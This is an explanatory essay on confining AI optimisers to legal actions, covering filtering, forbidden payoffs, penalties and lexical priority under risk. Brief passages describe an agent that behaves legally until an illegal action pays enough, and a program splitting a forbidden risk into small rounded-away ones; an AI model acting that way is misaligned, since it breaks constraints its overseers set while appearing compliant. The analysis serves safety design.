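# Constrained optimisation in AI systems: keeping an optimiser to a set of legal actions

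## Options, tasks, optimisers and legal sets

Constrained optimisation is the problem of finding a good option when some options are not allowed. In its textbook form, the aim is to maximise a function over the values that satisfy certain conditions. Examples include finding the fastest route that avoids toll roads, or the strongest bridge under a given weight. The solution is simply the best value that meets the conditions, but it is often hard to compute.

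AI systems raise the same problem in a less tidy form. A chess program or a language-model agent scores its possible next actions and chooses using the scores, and its designers want some of those actions never to happen. But many such systems don't always take the best option. Some settle for anything good enough, and others draw at random from the better options, sometimes by design, because many researchers in AI safety regard all-out maximisation as dangerous. The rule "remove the forbidden options and take the best of what remains" doesn't describe how these systems choose. In *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo asks whether a constraint can be imposed on an optimiser without knowing what kind of optimiser it is, and leaves the question to readers as an exercise.

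### Tasks and optimisers

An option is anything an optimiser can choose, and X is the set of all options. Different fields call options actions, moves, outputs, parameters or strategies. A task is a function u: X → R that assigns a payoff to each option, where R is the set of possible payoffs. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a traveller who picks a flight by cost alone. X is the set of available flights, and the task is the price list. If the traveller also minds changing planes, each payoff becomes a pair, a price and a number of stops. Payoffs can be anything, but in most of what follows they are real numbers.

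An optimiser is a rule ψ: (X → R) → P(X) that takes a task u and returns a set of options, where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Its input is the entire function u, which gives the payoff of every option. A function that takes another function as input is called a higher-order function. A familiar example is argmax, which returns the options with the highest payoff.

The set ψ(u) contains the options that the optimiser might choose, without specifying how likely each one is or which one it will pick. This makes the model easy to test, because only a choice outside ψ(u) refutes it. The set can also be empty. If the options are all the real numbers and the payoff of x is x itself, there is no highest payoff, so argmax returns the empty set. Nardo suggests reading an empty set as a program that throws an error or never halts. An optimiser is total if it never returns the empty set for any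 task.

The idea came from mathematical logic, where computer scientists studied proofs using functions of type (X → R) → X, which return a single option. They called these selection functions. *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2018; first circulated in 2014) adapted them for economists and let them return a set, because even argmax can produce a tie. Nardo's optimiser is the same object under a new name, and Nardo's task is what the economists call a context.

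### Why not a utility function?

Economists usually describe an agent as maximising a utility function, but this is awkward for some agents. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a contest in which three judges vote for contestant A or contestant B and the majority decides. One judge does not care who wins and only wants to have voted for the winner. The outcome "A wins" is not enough to tell whether this judge is satisfied, because that also depends on how the judge voted. A modeller can rank every complete pattern of votes by hand, which is quick for three judges but slow and error-prone for twenty. It is simpler to describe the judge as an optimiser that chooses any vote x for which u(x) = x, where u(x) is the contestant who wins if the judge votes x.

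Nardo chose this definition because it still applies when agents are combined. Suppose two optimisers play a game and reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of options from which neither gains by switching alone. *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 2]* shows that the rule "return the equilibria of this game" is also an optimiser, whose options are the pairs. Under narrower definitions, combining two optimisers need not produce another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two utility-maximisers both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation, so together they do not behave like a maximiser of anything the two of them value.

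Describing an agent by the payoffs it accepts is not enough either. In Nardo's example, two children, Angelica and Tommy, have a cookie each. If only Angelica is awake, she steals Tommy's cookie, and if only Tommy is awake, he gets them both into trouble. If both are awake or both are asleep, each keeps one cookie. Both awake is an equilibrium, but both asleep is not, because Angelica would do better to wake up. The payoffs are identical in these two cases, so a definition based only on payoffs cannot distinguish them. The empty set is included because two maximisers who play matching pennies have no equilibrium in pure choices.

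One commenter on *Game Theory without Argmax [Part 1]* argues that a maximiser with some suitable utility function would also produce most of the behaviour that the wider definition admits, and asks what problem in AI safety needs anything more. The objection is right for a single task on a fixed set of options. If whatever the agent would choose has a payoff of 1 and every other option has a payoff of 0, a maximiser will copy the agent exactly.

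A utility function that matches an agent's choice from one set of options is a much weaker guide to its choices once options are removed. Hedges and colleagues describe a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. On a list with bottles at 20, 30 and 40 euros, the diner orders the one at 30, and so does a maximiser whose utility peaks at that bottle. If the 40-euro bottle is removed, the diner switches to the one at 20, while the maximiser stays with the one at 30. The utility function captured only the diner's choice from the original list, whereas the diner's rule determines how the choice changes with the list. Anyone who wants to remove options from an optimiser needs to know how its choice will change.

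### Six optimisers to test

A reader's reply to Nardo's post gives a small example for comparing optimisers. A professor is choosing among three students: Alice, with a score of 5, Bob, with 4, and Charlie, with 0. The professor is willing to pick any student who scores at least the class average. In the original, the professor despises Charlie and ignores him. In this version, Charlie is ineligible and the professor has to respect that. Before taking eligibility into account, six different professors would choose as follows.

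| Optimiser | ψ(u) | Choice among all three students |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | {x : u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in X} | Alice |
| Argmin | {x : u(x) ≤ u(y) for every y in X} | Charlie |
| Satisficer with anchor s | {x : u(x) ≥ u(s)} | Alice or Bob, if s is Bob |
| Better-than-average | {x : u(x) ≥ the mean of u over X} | Alice or Bob (the mean is 3) |
| Constant | S, for every task u | Charlie, if S = {Charlie} |
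| Quantiliser | {x : μ(x) > 0 and μ({y : u(y) > u(x)}) < q} | Alice or Bob, if q = 1/2 and μ is uniform |

Game theorists use argmin to model an adversary who wants the payoff to be as low as possible. The satisficer goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people and institutions mostly look for something good enough. Its anchor s is a fixed option that sets the standard, such as "do nothing" or a plan that a human has already approved. Argmax and the satisficer are both cases of a rule that accepts only the options that match or beat every anchor in a set. The rule is the satisficer when the set has a single anchor and argmax when it contains every option.

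The better-than-average optimiser resembles the averaging agent in Hedges and colleagues, which chooses the payoff nearest to the mean and so would pick Bob. The constant optimiser ignores the task. Nardo uses it to include non-agents in the same framework, as well as programs that always cooperate or always defect, whatever the game.

The quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed, uses a base distribution μ, which assigns each option a probability and represents some ordinary or trusted way of choosing. It sorts the options by payoff, keeps the best fraction q of the probability and draws at random from that. This is attractive for safety because it limits how much harm the quantiliser can do relative to the base distribution. The formula in the table lists the options it could draw. With three equally likely students and q = 1/2, the best half of the probability covers all of Alice's third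 and part of Bob's, so the quantiliser could draw either student.

These rules differ in how much of the task they use. Nardo calls an optimiser consequentialist if, within any one task, two options with the same payoff are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. Argmax and better-than-average are consequentialist, but the constant optimiser generally is not. A stricter property is context-independence, which means that the set of attainable payoffs determines which payoffs are acceptable, regardless of how many options lead to each. Argmax has this property too, but better-than-average does not. For example, in a class with scores of 5, 3, 0 and 0, the mean is 2, so better-than-average accepts a student with 3. In a class with scores of 5, 5, 3 and 0, the mean is 3.25, so it rejects a student with 3, even though the attainable payoffs are 5, 3 and 0 in both classes.

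### Legal sets and what they demand

The legal set L is the part of X from which the optimiser may choose. The rules of a game can determine it. In chess, for example, a move that leaves one's own king in check is illegal, however strong it would otherwise be. A designer can also determine the legal set, for example by allowing a coding agent to edit only the files in one folder. The law can too, as when a rent cap prohibits a program that sets rents from choosing any rent above the cap. The term "legal" covers all three cases, and the mathematics is the same in each.

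Hedges and colleagues define such a set in an example about honesty. An agent has a set X of ways to make money, and L is the subset of X that is legal. The honest agent always chooses the highest-paying action in L. A second agent does the same unless some illegal action pays more than a threshold T, in which case it chooses the highest-paying action in X. If the best legal action pays 100, the best illegal action pays 150 and T is 200, both agents choose the legal action, so an observer cannot tell them apart. If the best illegal action pays 250 instead, the second agent chooses it. Legal behaviour on the observed tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is constrained.

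The same paper discusses two ways of representing a forbidden action, both from the economist Amartya Sen. One assigns a suitably negative value to the action's outcome and lets the agent maximise as before. The other removes the action from the set of options before the agent maximises. Both lead to the same choice in Sen's examples, but he objected to treating the altered values as the agent's preferences, because a person who follows a rule may not want its result. The difference matters to a designer because the first method changes the task while the second changes the set of options, and a decision rule other than argmax may respond differently to those changes.

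Confining an optimiser ψ to L without breaking it places three requirements on the confined version, ψ′.

1. Every choice is legal: ψ′(u) is a subset of L for every task u.
2. Something comes out whenever a legal option exists: if L is not empty, then ψ′(u) is not empty either.
3. Illegal options have no effect on the choice among legal ones: if two tasks u and v give the same payoffs to everything in L, then ψ′(u) = ψ′(v).

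The first demand covers every task, including those where an illegal option has an extremely high payoff, which is where Hedges's second agent fails. The second demand needs a qualification when L is infinite, because there may be no best legal option. For example, if the legal options are all the numbers below 1 and the payoff of x is x, even a maximiser perfectly confined to L has nothing to return. Argmax does not have this problem when there are finitely many options.

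The third demand makes the professor's case interesting. Charlie's score of 0 lowers the class average to 3, so Bob's score of 4 is above average. The average among the eligible students alone is 4.5, which is higher than Bob's score. Bob is therefore acceptable only because of Charlie, whom the professor may not pick. A professor who ignored Charlie would choose Alice, whatever Charlie scored.

The three demands are still not sufficient, because a professor who always picks Alice, without looking at any scores, meets all of them. The confined optimiser must also be recognisably the old one with fewer options. In particular, if every option is legal, ψ′ must be ψ. For argmax, everyone agrees that the confined optimiser should pick the best legal option, and for the better-than-average professor it seems natural to take the mean over eligible students. But ψ is defined only for tasks on the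 whole of X, and that definition does not determine what the same rule would be on a smaller set.

### Policies and states

Much of the practical work on constraints comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the program is in a state, which is everything about the situation that matters for what comes next, such as the position on a chessboard. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over many steps. In a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model's probabilities for that token. The terms "options" and "tasks" apply at two levels. Within one state, the options are the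 actions, and the task is the program's estimate of how well each will turn out. The legal set can change from state to state, as it does in chess after every move, and a constraint at this level stops a finished program from taking a particular action. Over the course of training, the options are entire policies, the payoff of a policy is its expected total reward, and the optimiser is the training procedure, so a constraint at this level affects which program the training produces.

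## Discarding illegal choices after optimisation

The simplest way to confine an optimiser is to let it choose as usual and then discard any illegal choices. The filtered optimiser is ψ′(u) = ψ(u) ∩ L, which contains the options that are both acceptable to ψ and legal. For example, a program might propose several rents for a flat, and a separate check might delete those above the rent cap. Filtering is an agnostic construction, meaning that it uses no knowledge of how the optimiser chooses, so the same check would work equally well on a maximiser, a satisficer or a program that nobody understands. Filtering also guarantees that every choice is legal, however high an illegal option scores under u.

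Filtering out illegal choices after optimisation can leave nothing to choose, even when a best legal option exists. In Nardo's example, the options are all the real numbers and the payoff of x is cos x, which reaches its maximum of 1 at every multiple of 2π. Argmax returns all of those multiples. If the legal set is [0, 4π], filtering keeps 0, 2π and 4π, which are the best legal options. If the legal set is [π/4, π/2], filtering keeps nothing, because the interval contains no multiple of 2π. A maximiser confined to this interval should choose π/4, since the cosine falls from about 0.71 there to 0 at π/2.

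This would happen often in practice. Suppose a maximiser has 100 options with different payoffs, and 90 of them are legal. If legality is unrelated to payoff, the best option is illegal in one task out of ten on average, and the filter then returns nothing even though 90 legal options exist. The failure is more frequent when illegal options tend to have high payoffs, which is often why they were made illegal. In a city where the market rent is above the cap, a rent-maximiser would always choose an illegal rent, so the filter would always return nothing.

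An empty result is easy to notice, and a program can respond by raising an error or asking a person. But illegal options still affect the outcome. If the ineligible student Charlie scores 0, a professor who wants the highest score picks Alice, who has 5. If Charlie scores 6 instead, the professor picks him and the filter then removes him, leaving nobody, even though the eligible students' scores have not changed.

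### Legal choices that are still wrong

Filtering can also fail when legal choices remain. Charlie's 0 pulls the mean down, so the better-than-average professor accepts both Alice, on 5, and Bob, on 4. Both are eligible, so the filter removes neither, and the professor may pick Bob. The same rule would reject Bob if it were applied only to eligible students, but checking the decision for legality would not reveal this.

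An ineligible student with a high score causes the opposite mistake. Suppose Charlie is now eligible, and a fourth student, Dana, scored 9 but is ineligible. The mean of all four scores is 4.5, so the professor accepts Alice and Dana, and the filter then removes Dana. Without Dana's score, the mean would be 3 and Bob would be acceptable too. If Dana had scored 20, the mean would be 7.25, so the professor would accept only Dana and the filter would leave nobody.

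With only Charlie ineligible, five of the professors compare as follows.

| Optimiser | Choice from all three | After filtering | Choice from Alice and Bob alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| Argmin | Charlie | Nobody | Bob |
| Satisficer with Bob as anchor | Alice or Bob | Alice or Bob | Alice or Bob |
| Better-than-average | Alice or Bob | Alice or Bob | Alice |
| Constant (always Charlie) | Charlie | Nobody | Nobody |

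Better-than-average is the only one of the five for which the filter returns a student whom the rule itself would reject.

### A test from the theory of choice

The last column of the table assumes that each rule is also defined for smaller sets of options. We can then fix the payoffs and vary the menu, the set of options on offer. Economists write c(S) for the options that the rule accepts from menu S, and call c a choice function. In this notation, c(X) is ψ(u), the right answer under the constraint is c(L), and filtering is correct when c(L) = c(X) ∩ L.

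In 1959 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed a condition of nearly this form. If menu S is part of menu T, and some choice from T lies in S, then the choices from S are exactly the choices from T that lie in S. In symbols, c(S) = c(T) ∩ S whenever c(T) ∩ S is not empty. Under this condition, with X as the larger menu and L as the smaller one, filtering gives the right answer whenever it gives any answer. According to Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, Arrow was partly motivated by group decision-making, where economists wanted a group's choices to be reasonably consistent from one menu to another.

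Amartya Sen later split this kind of consistency into two properties, each of which rules out a different mistake.

- **Alpha:** if S is part of T, and x is a choice from T that lies in S, then x is also a choice from S. The fastest runner in the world, if she is Jamaican, is also the fastest runner in Jamaica.
- **Beta:** if S is part of T, x and y are both choices from S, and y is also a choice from T, then x is a choice from T as well. If two Jamaicans share the national record and one of them holds the world record, so does the other.

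If alpha holds, a filter never lets through an option that the rule would reject when choosing from the legal menu. If beta also holds, a filter that returns anything returns every option the rule would choose from that menu. Together, alpha and beta are equivalent to Arrow's condition. Alpha is the older idea. Border traces it to Herman Chernoff's work on statistical decisions and to John Nash's work on bargaining, where it was called "independence of irrelevant alternatives". For optimisers that draw at random, such as quantilisers, the counterpart is Luce's rule, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are removed.

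The better-than-average rule violates both properties. It violates alpha because Bob is acceptable when Charlie is on the menu but unacceptable when Charlie is not. It violates beta in the example with Dana, where Alice and Bob are both acceptable among the eligible students, but only Alice remains acceptable once Dana joins them.

### Why maximisers pass the test

A theorem shows that a rule that chooses at least one option from every finite menu satisfies Arrow's condition exactly when it always picks whatever ranks highest in some fixed ranking of the options. The ranking must be complete, so that any two options compare, and transitive, so that if x ranks at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. Ties are allowed.

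*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) calls this result foundational and credits it to Arrow and Sen. Economists usually state it using the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, if a rule accepts x from one menu containing both x and y, it never accepts y while rejecting x from another such menu. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* notes that the weak axiom is equivalent to alpha and beta together when the rule covers every menu of up to three options.

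One direction of the proof starts from a rule that picks the top of a ranking. If one of the top options in X is legal, no legal option ranks above it. The best legal options are therefore the legal ones that tie with it, and the filter keeps exactly those.

To prove the other direction, we build the ranking from the choices. We rank x at least as high as y if the rule accepts x when x and y are the only options. The rule always accepts something, so any two options can be compared. Now suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, that y ranks at least as high as z, and that all three are offered.

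1. The rule accepts at least one of the three. If it accepts z, Arrow's condition applied to the pair {y, z} shows that it also accepts y, because it accepts y from that pair.
2. If it accepts y, the same argument with the pair {x, y} shows that it also accepts x. So it accepts x in every case.
3. Arrow's condition applied to {x, z} then shows that it accepts x from that pair, so x ranks at least as high as z.

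The ranking is therefore transitive. If the rule accepts an option from a larger menu, it must also accept that option in a pair with each other option on the menu, so the option ranks at the top. Conversely, a top-ranked option is acceptable in a pair with any option that the rule accepts from the larger menu, so the rule accepts the top-ranked option from that menu too.

The ranking doesn't have to follow the payoffs or be sensible. Argmin satisfies Arrow's condition because it maximises the reverse order. Border describes a person who is afraid of odd numbers and so prefers $2 to $1001, and $1001 to $1. This person takes $1001 when the alternative is $1, and $2 when all three are on offer. These choices maximise a ranking, even though most people would call them irrational, so a filter will never return the wrong sum. It will return nothing if $2 is forbidden.

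The theorem covers rules that apply to every finite menu. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) point out that Arrow and Sen both assumed this, whereas a more flexible approach allows any collection of menus. A designer with one task and one legal set needs the filter to be right only for that pair, which is possible even with the better-than-average rule. For example, if Bob had scored 1 instead of 4, the professor would accept only Alice, whether or not Charlie was an option. But if an optimiser always chooses something and doesn't maximise a ranking, the filter will return a wrong, non-empty answer for some menu and some legal part of it. The filter's output doesn't show when this has happened, so someone who doesn't know what kind of optimiser they have can't rely on it.

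### Several aims and several voters

Some reasonable agents satisfy only alpha. Suppose a traveller cares about price and the number of stops, and rejects a flight only if another is better on one count and no worse on the other. One flight costs 100 euros with one stop, another costs 120 euros with one stop, and a direct flight costs 200 euros. The traveller accepts the first and the third. If company policy forbids the airline that runs the 100-euro flight, the filter leaves only the direct flight. But the 120-euro flight would also be acceptable on the legal menu, because only the 100-euro flight beats it. This failure is milder than the professor's, since the filter hasn't returned anything the traveller would reject, but it forces the traveller to spend an extra 80 euros.

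Schenone shows that a rule can choose only options that nothing else on the menu beats, even when the comparisons behind it don't form a transitive ranking. In one example, a holidaymaker prefers Amsterdam to Brussels but is indifferent between Korea and either city. Offered all three, they accept Amsterdam or Korea. If Amsterdam is then ruled out, filtering the accepted options leaves only Korea, although the holidaymaker would be just as willing to go to Brussels.

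Voting can violate alpha as well. Suppose nine programs vote on an agent's next action, and the action with the most votes wins. Four rank the actions A, B, C, from best to worst, three rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, B, A. A wins with four votes. If C is illegal, the filter still returns A, even though most of the programs prefer B. In a vote between A and B alone, the two programs that voted for C would switch to B, which would win by five votes to four.

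A different voting rule might avoid this particular mistake, but filtering is guaranteed to be right only for a group whose choices maximise a ranking, that is, a transitive preference relation. Arrow's impossibility theorem, as *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes it, shows that no method of group choice can meet this condition together with three other intuitive criteria. Researchers tried requiring only that the choices maximise some relation, transitive or not. Some methods meet this weaker condition and the other three criteria, but most of them give certain voters a weak form of dictatorial power.

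### Satisficers and fixed standards

Filtering works well on satisficers, even though they don't look for the best option. A satisficer with a fixed threshold t accepts every option with a payoff of at least t. Whether it accepts an option doesn't depend on the other options, so removing some doesn't change which of the rest it accepts. The equation c(S) = c(T) ∩ S therefore holds for every pair of menus, even when both sides are empty. If no legal option reaches the threshold, the filter returns nothing, as would the same satisficer given only the legal options.

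The theorem about rankings covers only rules that always choose something, so this does not contradict it. A satisficer ranks options on two levels, good enough and not good enough. It picks from the top level when it can, and chooses nothing when only the bottom level is available.

Rules that accept or reject each option independently of the others are also the only ones for which filtering is always right, even when it leaves no options. If the equation holds for every pair of menus, it holds when the smaller menu contains only x, so the rule accepts x from a larger menu exactly when it would accept x on its own. Argmax doesn't meet this stricter standard, because it accepts Bob when he is the only candidate but not when Alice is there too.

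A satisficer with an anchor accepts any option whose payoff is at least as high as the anchor's. If the anchor is legal, at least the anchor always survives the filter, and illegal options have no influence on the result, so the satisficer is properly confined. If the anchor is illegal, its payoff still sets the threshold for the legal options. A professor who accepts anyone scoring at least as high as Dana, who is ineligible, would choose nobody because no eligible candidate scores that high. This would happen even if the filter were there only to exclude Dana.

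### Is it irrational to depend on the menu?

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. On this view, an optimiser that fails Arrow's condition isn't necessarily irrational, and designers needn't reject it on that ground alone. Its dependence on the menu may be reasonable once the reason for it is clear.

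Schenone discusses an example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in which a diner chooses chicken over steak tartare when these are the only dishes, but chooses the steak when the menu also has frog legs. This violates alpha, but it makes sense, because a restaurant that serves frog legs is probably good enough to be trusted with raw beef. Suppose a doctor has forbidden the diner to eat frog legs. Their presence on the menu is still evidence that the kitchen is good, so the diner should have the steak, which is what the filter returns. If the restaurant has never served frog legs, the diner should have the chicken. The right choice can therefore depend on whether an option is forbidden or doesn't exist, even though the agent has the same legal set in both cases.

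Norms can have the same effect. Suppose a diner always orders the second most expensive wine, and an employer refuses to pay for the 40-euro bottle, leaving those at 20 and 30. If the diner wants to look modest to guests who can see the whole list, the 30-euro bottle is still a good choice, and filtering gives the right result. If the diner wants to avoid ordering the most expensive wine the employer will pay for, the right choice is the 20-euro bottle. The diner's orders before the rule fit both explanations.

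A common reply to such examples is that they describe the options in too little detail. "Steak in a good restaurant" and "steak in an unknown restaurant" are different options, and a diner who distinguishes them may be maximising a ranking after all. But if every option's description includes the menu it came from, no option ever appears on two menus, and no pattern of choices can violate alpha. To avoid that, the description has to include only the features of the menu that matter to the agent, and identifying them requires knowing why the agent cares about the menu.

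The same question arises for the professor who wants a better-than-average student. If the student should be above average among the candidates, Charlie's score is irrelevant and filtering wrongly leaves Bob in. If the point is to reward students who did better than the class as a whole, Charlie's score still counts towards the average and filtering correctly keeps Bob, but the designer has to accept that an ineligible student's score affects who can win. Both professors make the same choices whenever everyone is eligible.

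## Forbidden payoffs and penalties

We can also confine an optimiser by changing the payoffs of illegal options instead of filtering its output. Nardo's version uses a forbidden payoff, written ⊥, meaning that the optimiser selects an option with this payoff only if every option has it. For argmax, −∞ is a forbidden payoff. To confine an optimiser ψ, we replace the task u with a task u′ that gives every illegal option ⊥ and leaves the payoffs of legal options unchanged. The confined optimiser is ψ′(u) = ψ(u′).

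This avoids the empty results that filtering produces. In the cosine example, giving every number outside [π/4, π/2] a payoff of −∞ makes argmax correctly return π/4.

If at least one legal option has a payoff other than ⊥, then ψ accepts no option with a payoff of ⊥. Every illegal option has a payoff of ⊥, so ψ accepts only legal ones. The condition matters when ordinary payoffs can also be −∞. If every legal option has a payoff of −∞, the illegal options tie with them and argmax accepts them all.

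### Illegal options that still count

Suppose scores run from 0 to 5. The better-than-average professor accepts a student with 0 only if the mean is 0, meaning everybody scored 0. So 0 is a forbidden payoff for this professor. But if the ineligible Charlie gets 0, the professor still accepts both Alice and Bob, just as with filtering, although only Alice beats the average of the eligible students.

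The construction replaces Charlie's score with a 0, whatever it was, so the choice depends only on the eligible students' scores and the number of ineligible students. That satisfies the formal version of the third demand on a confined optimiser, but Charlie's presence still lowers the average. Suppose three eligible students score 5, 4 and 2. Their mean is about 3.7, so the student with 2 should fail. Adding one ineligible student lowers the mean to 2.75, and the student with 2 still fails, but adding three lowers it to about 1.8, and that student passes. If the options were a language model's tokens, and a format allowed only a few out of a hundred thousand, the mean would be close to 0 and almost any legal token with a positive payoff would pass.

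A lower payoff makes this worse. If Charlie gets −1000, the mean is about −330, so every eligible student passes but Charlie does not. If he gets −∞, the payoff that works best on a maximiser, the mean is also −∞. Every student then reaches the mean, including Charlie, so this professor accepts an illegal option.

Some payoffs do give the right answer. If Charlie gets 4, the mean is about 4.3, so Alice passes while Bob and Charlie fail. More generally, the designer can give every illegal option slightly less than the mean of the legal ones, which lowers the overall mean only slightly and keeps illegal options below it. However, this payoff has to change with the task. If Alice had scored 2 and Bob 1, giving Charlie 4 would make him the only acceptable student. The designer also has to know that the optimiser compares payoffs with the mean, and has to work out the mean of the legal options.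 Once the designer has that mean, it would be simpler to apply the rule to the legal options directly.

Here is how the six professors choose when the ineligible Charlie gets an infinite payoff of either sign.

| Optimiser | Charlie gets −∞ | Charlie gets +∞ | Choice from Alice and Bob alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | Alice | Charlie | Alice |
| Argmin | Charlie | Bob | Bob |
| Satisficer with Bob as anchor | Alice or Bob | Anyone | Alice or Bob |
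| Better-than-average | Anyone | Charlie | Alice |
| Constant (always Charlie) | Charlie | Charlie | Nobody |
| Quantiliser (q = 1/2, μ uniform) | Alice or Bob | Alice or Charlie | Alice |

Giving ineligible students a payoff of −∞ fails with the quantiliser because it keeps the best half of all the probability, including Charlie's third. Half of the total is three quarters of Alice and Bob's combined probability, so the quantiliser is less selective than it should be. If only Alice were eligible, her third wouldn't fill the half, and the quantiliser would draw an ineligible student one time in three.

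No payoff is forbidden for both argmax and argmin. To prove this, take any payoff ⊥ and a task in which one option has payoff ⊥ and every other option has payoff r, where r ≠ ⊥.

1. If ⊥ is higher than r, argmax accepts the option that pays ⊥.
2. If ⊥ is lower than r, argmin accepts it.
3. Either way, one of the two accepts ⊥ when another payoff is available, so ⊥ isn't forbidden for both.

Nardo's construction is therefore not agnostic, because choosing ⊥ requires knowing whether a program is maximising or minimising, and the wrong choice makes the program choose illegal options. Some optimisers have no forbidden payoff. The constant optimiser ignores payoffs, and a satisficer with an anchor always accepts the anchor. Setting ⊥ to −∞ still keeps the satisficer to legal options if the anchor is legal and has a finite payoff, but if the anchor is illegal, its own payoff becomes −∞ and the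 satisficer accepts every option.

### How large must a penalty be?

Reinforcement learning averages rewards over many attempts, and a single −∞ would make the average −∞. Designers therefore often subtract a finite penalty c from the payoff of each illegal option. Suppose a maximiser makes a single choice, and let M be the best legal payoff and N the best illegal one. The best illegal option is worth N − c after the penalty, so argmax chooses only legal options exactly when c is greater than N − M.

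For example, if the market rent for a flat is 2,400 euros and the cap is 2,000, a program that maximises rent will respect the cap when the penalty for exceeding it is more than 400 euros. Raising the penalty further makes no difference, because the program already chooses the highest legal rent.

For a satisficer that accepts any rent of at least 1,500 euros, the penalty must be more than 900 to bring the illegal rent of 2,400 below that threshold. A penalty of 500 would control the maximiser but not the satisficer, which would value the illegal rent at 1,900 and accept it. For a better-than-average optimiser, a larger penalty also lowers the standard that legal options have to meet. The right penalty therefore depends on the kind of optimiser as well as on the payoffs.

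A learning program rarely knows N − M, the gain from breaking the rule. It is still trying to find the best legal option, whose payoff is M, and it can measure N, the payoff of the best illegal option, only by breaking the rule. Both payoffs can change from state to state. A penalised maximiser obeys the rule only while breaking it gains less than the penalty c. Training with penalties also tends to waste attempts on illegal actions that an action mask would have ruled out.

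If rewards have a known range, the designer can choose a penalty that is guaranteed to be large enough. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and B, and the program counts a reward n steps away at γⁿ of its value. The total discounted reward from any point onwards is then at most B/(1 − γ), or 100B when γ is 0.99. A penalty above that outweighs any reward a violation could lead to, provided that the program always has a legal way to continue.

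This works only when the program is certain that an action is illegal. If an action has a probability p of breaking the rule, its expected penalty is p × c, so c must exceed the gain divided by p. Deterring a one-in-a-million risk takes a penalty more than a million times the gain. No finite penalty deters every risk, which makes an infinite one look attractive.

### Infinite penalties under uncertainty

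Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, values an option by multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An infinite penalty stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor choosing between three medicines for a disease that is fatal without treatment. All three cure it, but the first has a 0.2 probability of causing a fatal reaction, the second 0.01 and the third 0.00000001. The doctor should choose the third. But if a death has a payoff of −∞, all three medicines have an expected payoff of −∞, so a maximiser would accept any of them.

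Under an infinite penalty, an option with no risk of breaking a constraint beats every risky option, however little it achieves. A one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the constraint is enough to turn the best option into one of the worst. Expected utility theory normally has a continuity condition, under which a very slight change in the probabilities cannot make an impermissible option permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that infinite values typically violate this condition. A program in the real world can seldom rule out breaking a constraint completely, so an infinite penalty will often make all its options equal.

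*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises this kind of problem for absolutist ethics, which forbids certain acts whatever the consequences. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. An absolutist who forbids killing innocent people must decide how likely it has to be that the skier is innocent before shooting is wrong.

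In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three answers to the question of how likely innocence must be before a prohibition on punishing the innocent applies. If any chance is enough, no court could punish anyone. If innocence must be certain, the prohibition almost never applies. The third answer is a threshold, such as a 5% chance. But two independent acts that each carry a 4% risk carry a combined risk of about 7.8%. Each act is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, yet doing both is forbidden. Jackson and Smith regard this as a paradox and reject the threshold.

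Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend the risk limit by applying it to each potential victim separately. Two acts that endanger different people then don't add up, because neither person faces more than a 4% risk. Huemer objects that this makes it better to spread a risk than to reduce it. Suppose the limit is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying that city, which would kill a million innocent people. No individual in those cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the rule allows the second plan and forbids the first.

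Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to explain where a probability threshold could come from. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of payoff, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose somebody may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a match. Tarsney gives keeping the promise a payoff of +∞ and breaking it −∞. If there was no promise, the match is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Painting dominates the match exactly when the promise is at least 50% likely. This threshold depends on the infinite reward for keeping the promise. A designer who gives illegal outcomes −∞ and legal ones ordinary payoffs gets no threshold, because a safe option worth 5 can never reach 20, while the risky option might.

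Another response is to put rules and benefits on separate scales. Smith's model uses payoffs with several dimensions and ignores sufficiently small risks. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes something similar for AI systems. The program compares options by their expected violations of duty and uses expected value only to break ties. Because almost every action carries some risk, the program first rounds the expected violations. If it rounds to the nearest whole death, a 1% chance of killing one person counts as 0, so benefits can justify it. A 1% chance of killing a thousand people counts as 10, which no benefit can outweigh. Ignoring every probability below some limit would treat the two risks alike.

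Rounding has its own problems. In one of Barrington's examples, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, firing would kill her but save many other people. If it isn't, firing would only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save, so he shouldn't fire in either case. But before he knows which case he is in, the 1% risk rounds to zero, and the chance of saving many people makes firing the better option. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which a choice that is right in either case is also right before the agent knows which case holds. A program could also split one forbidden risk into many small ones that each round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the program takes more risks, so the program must keep count of them.

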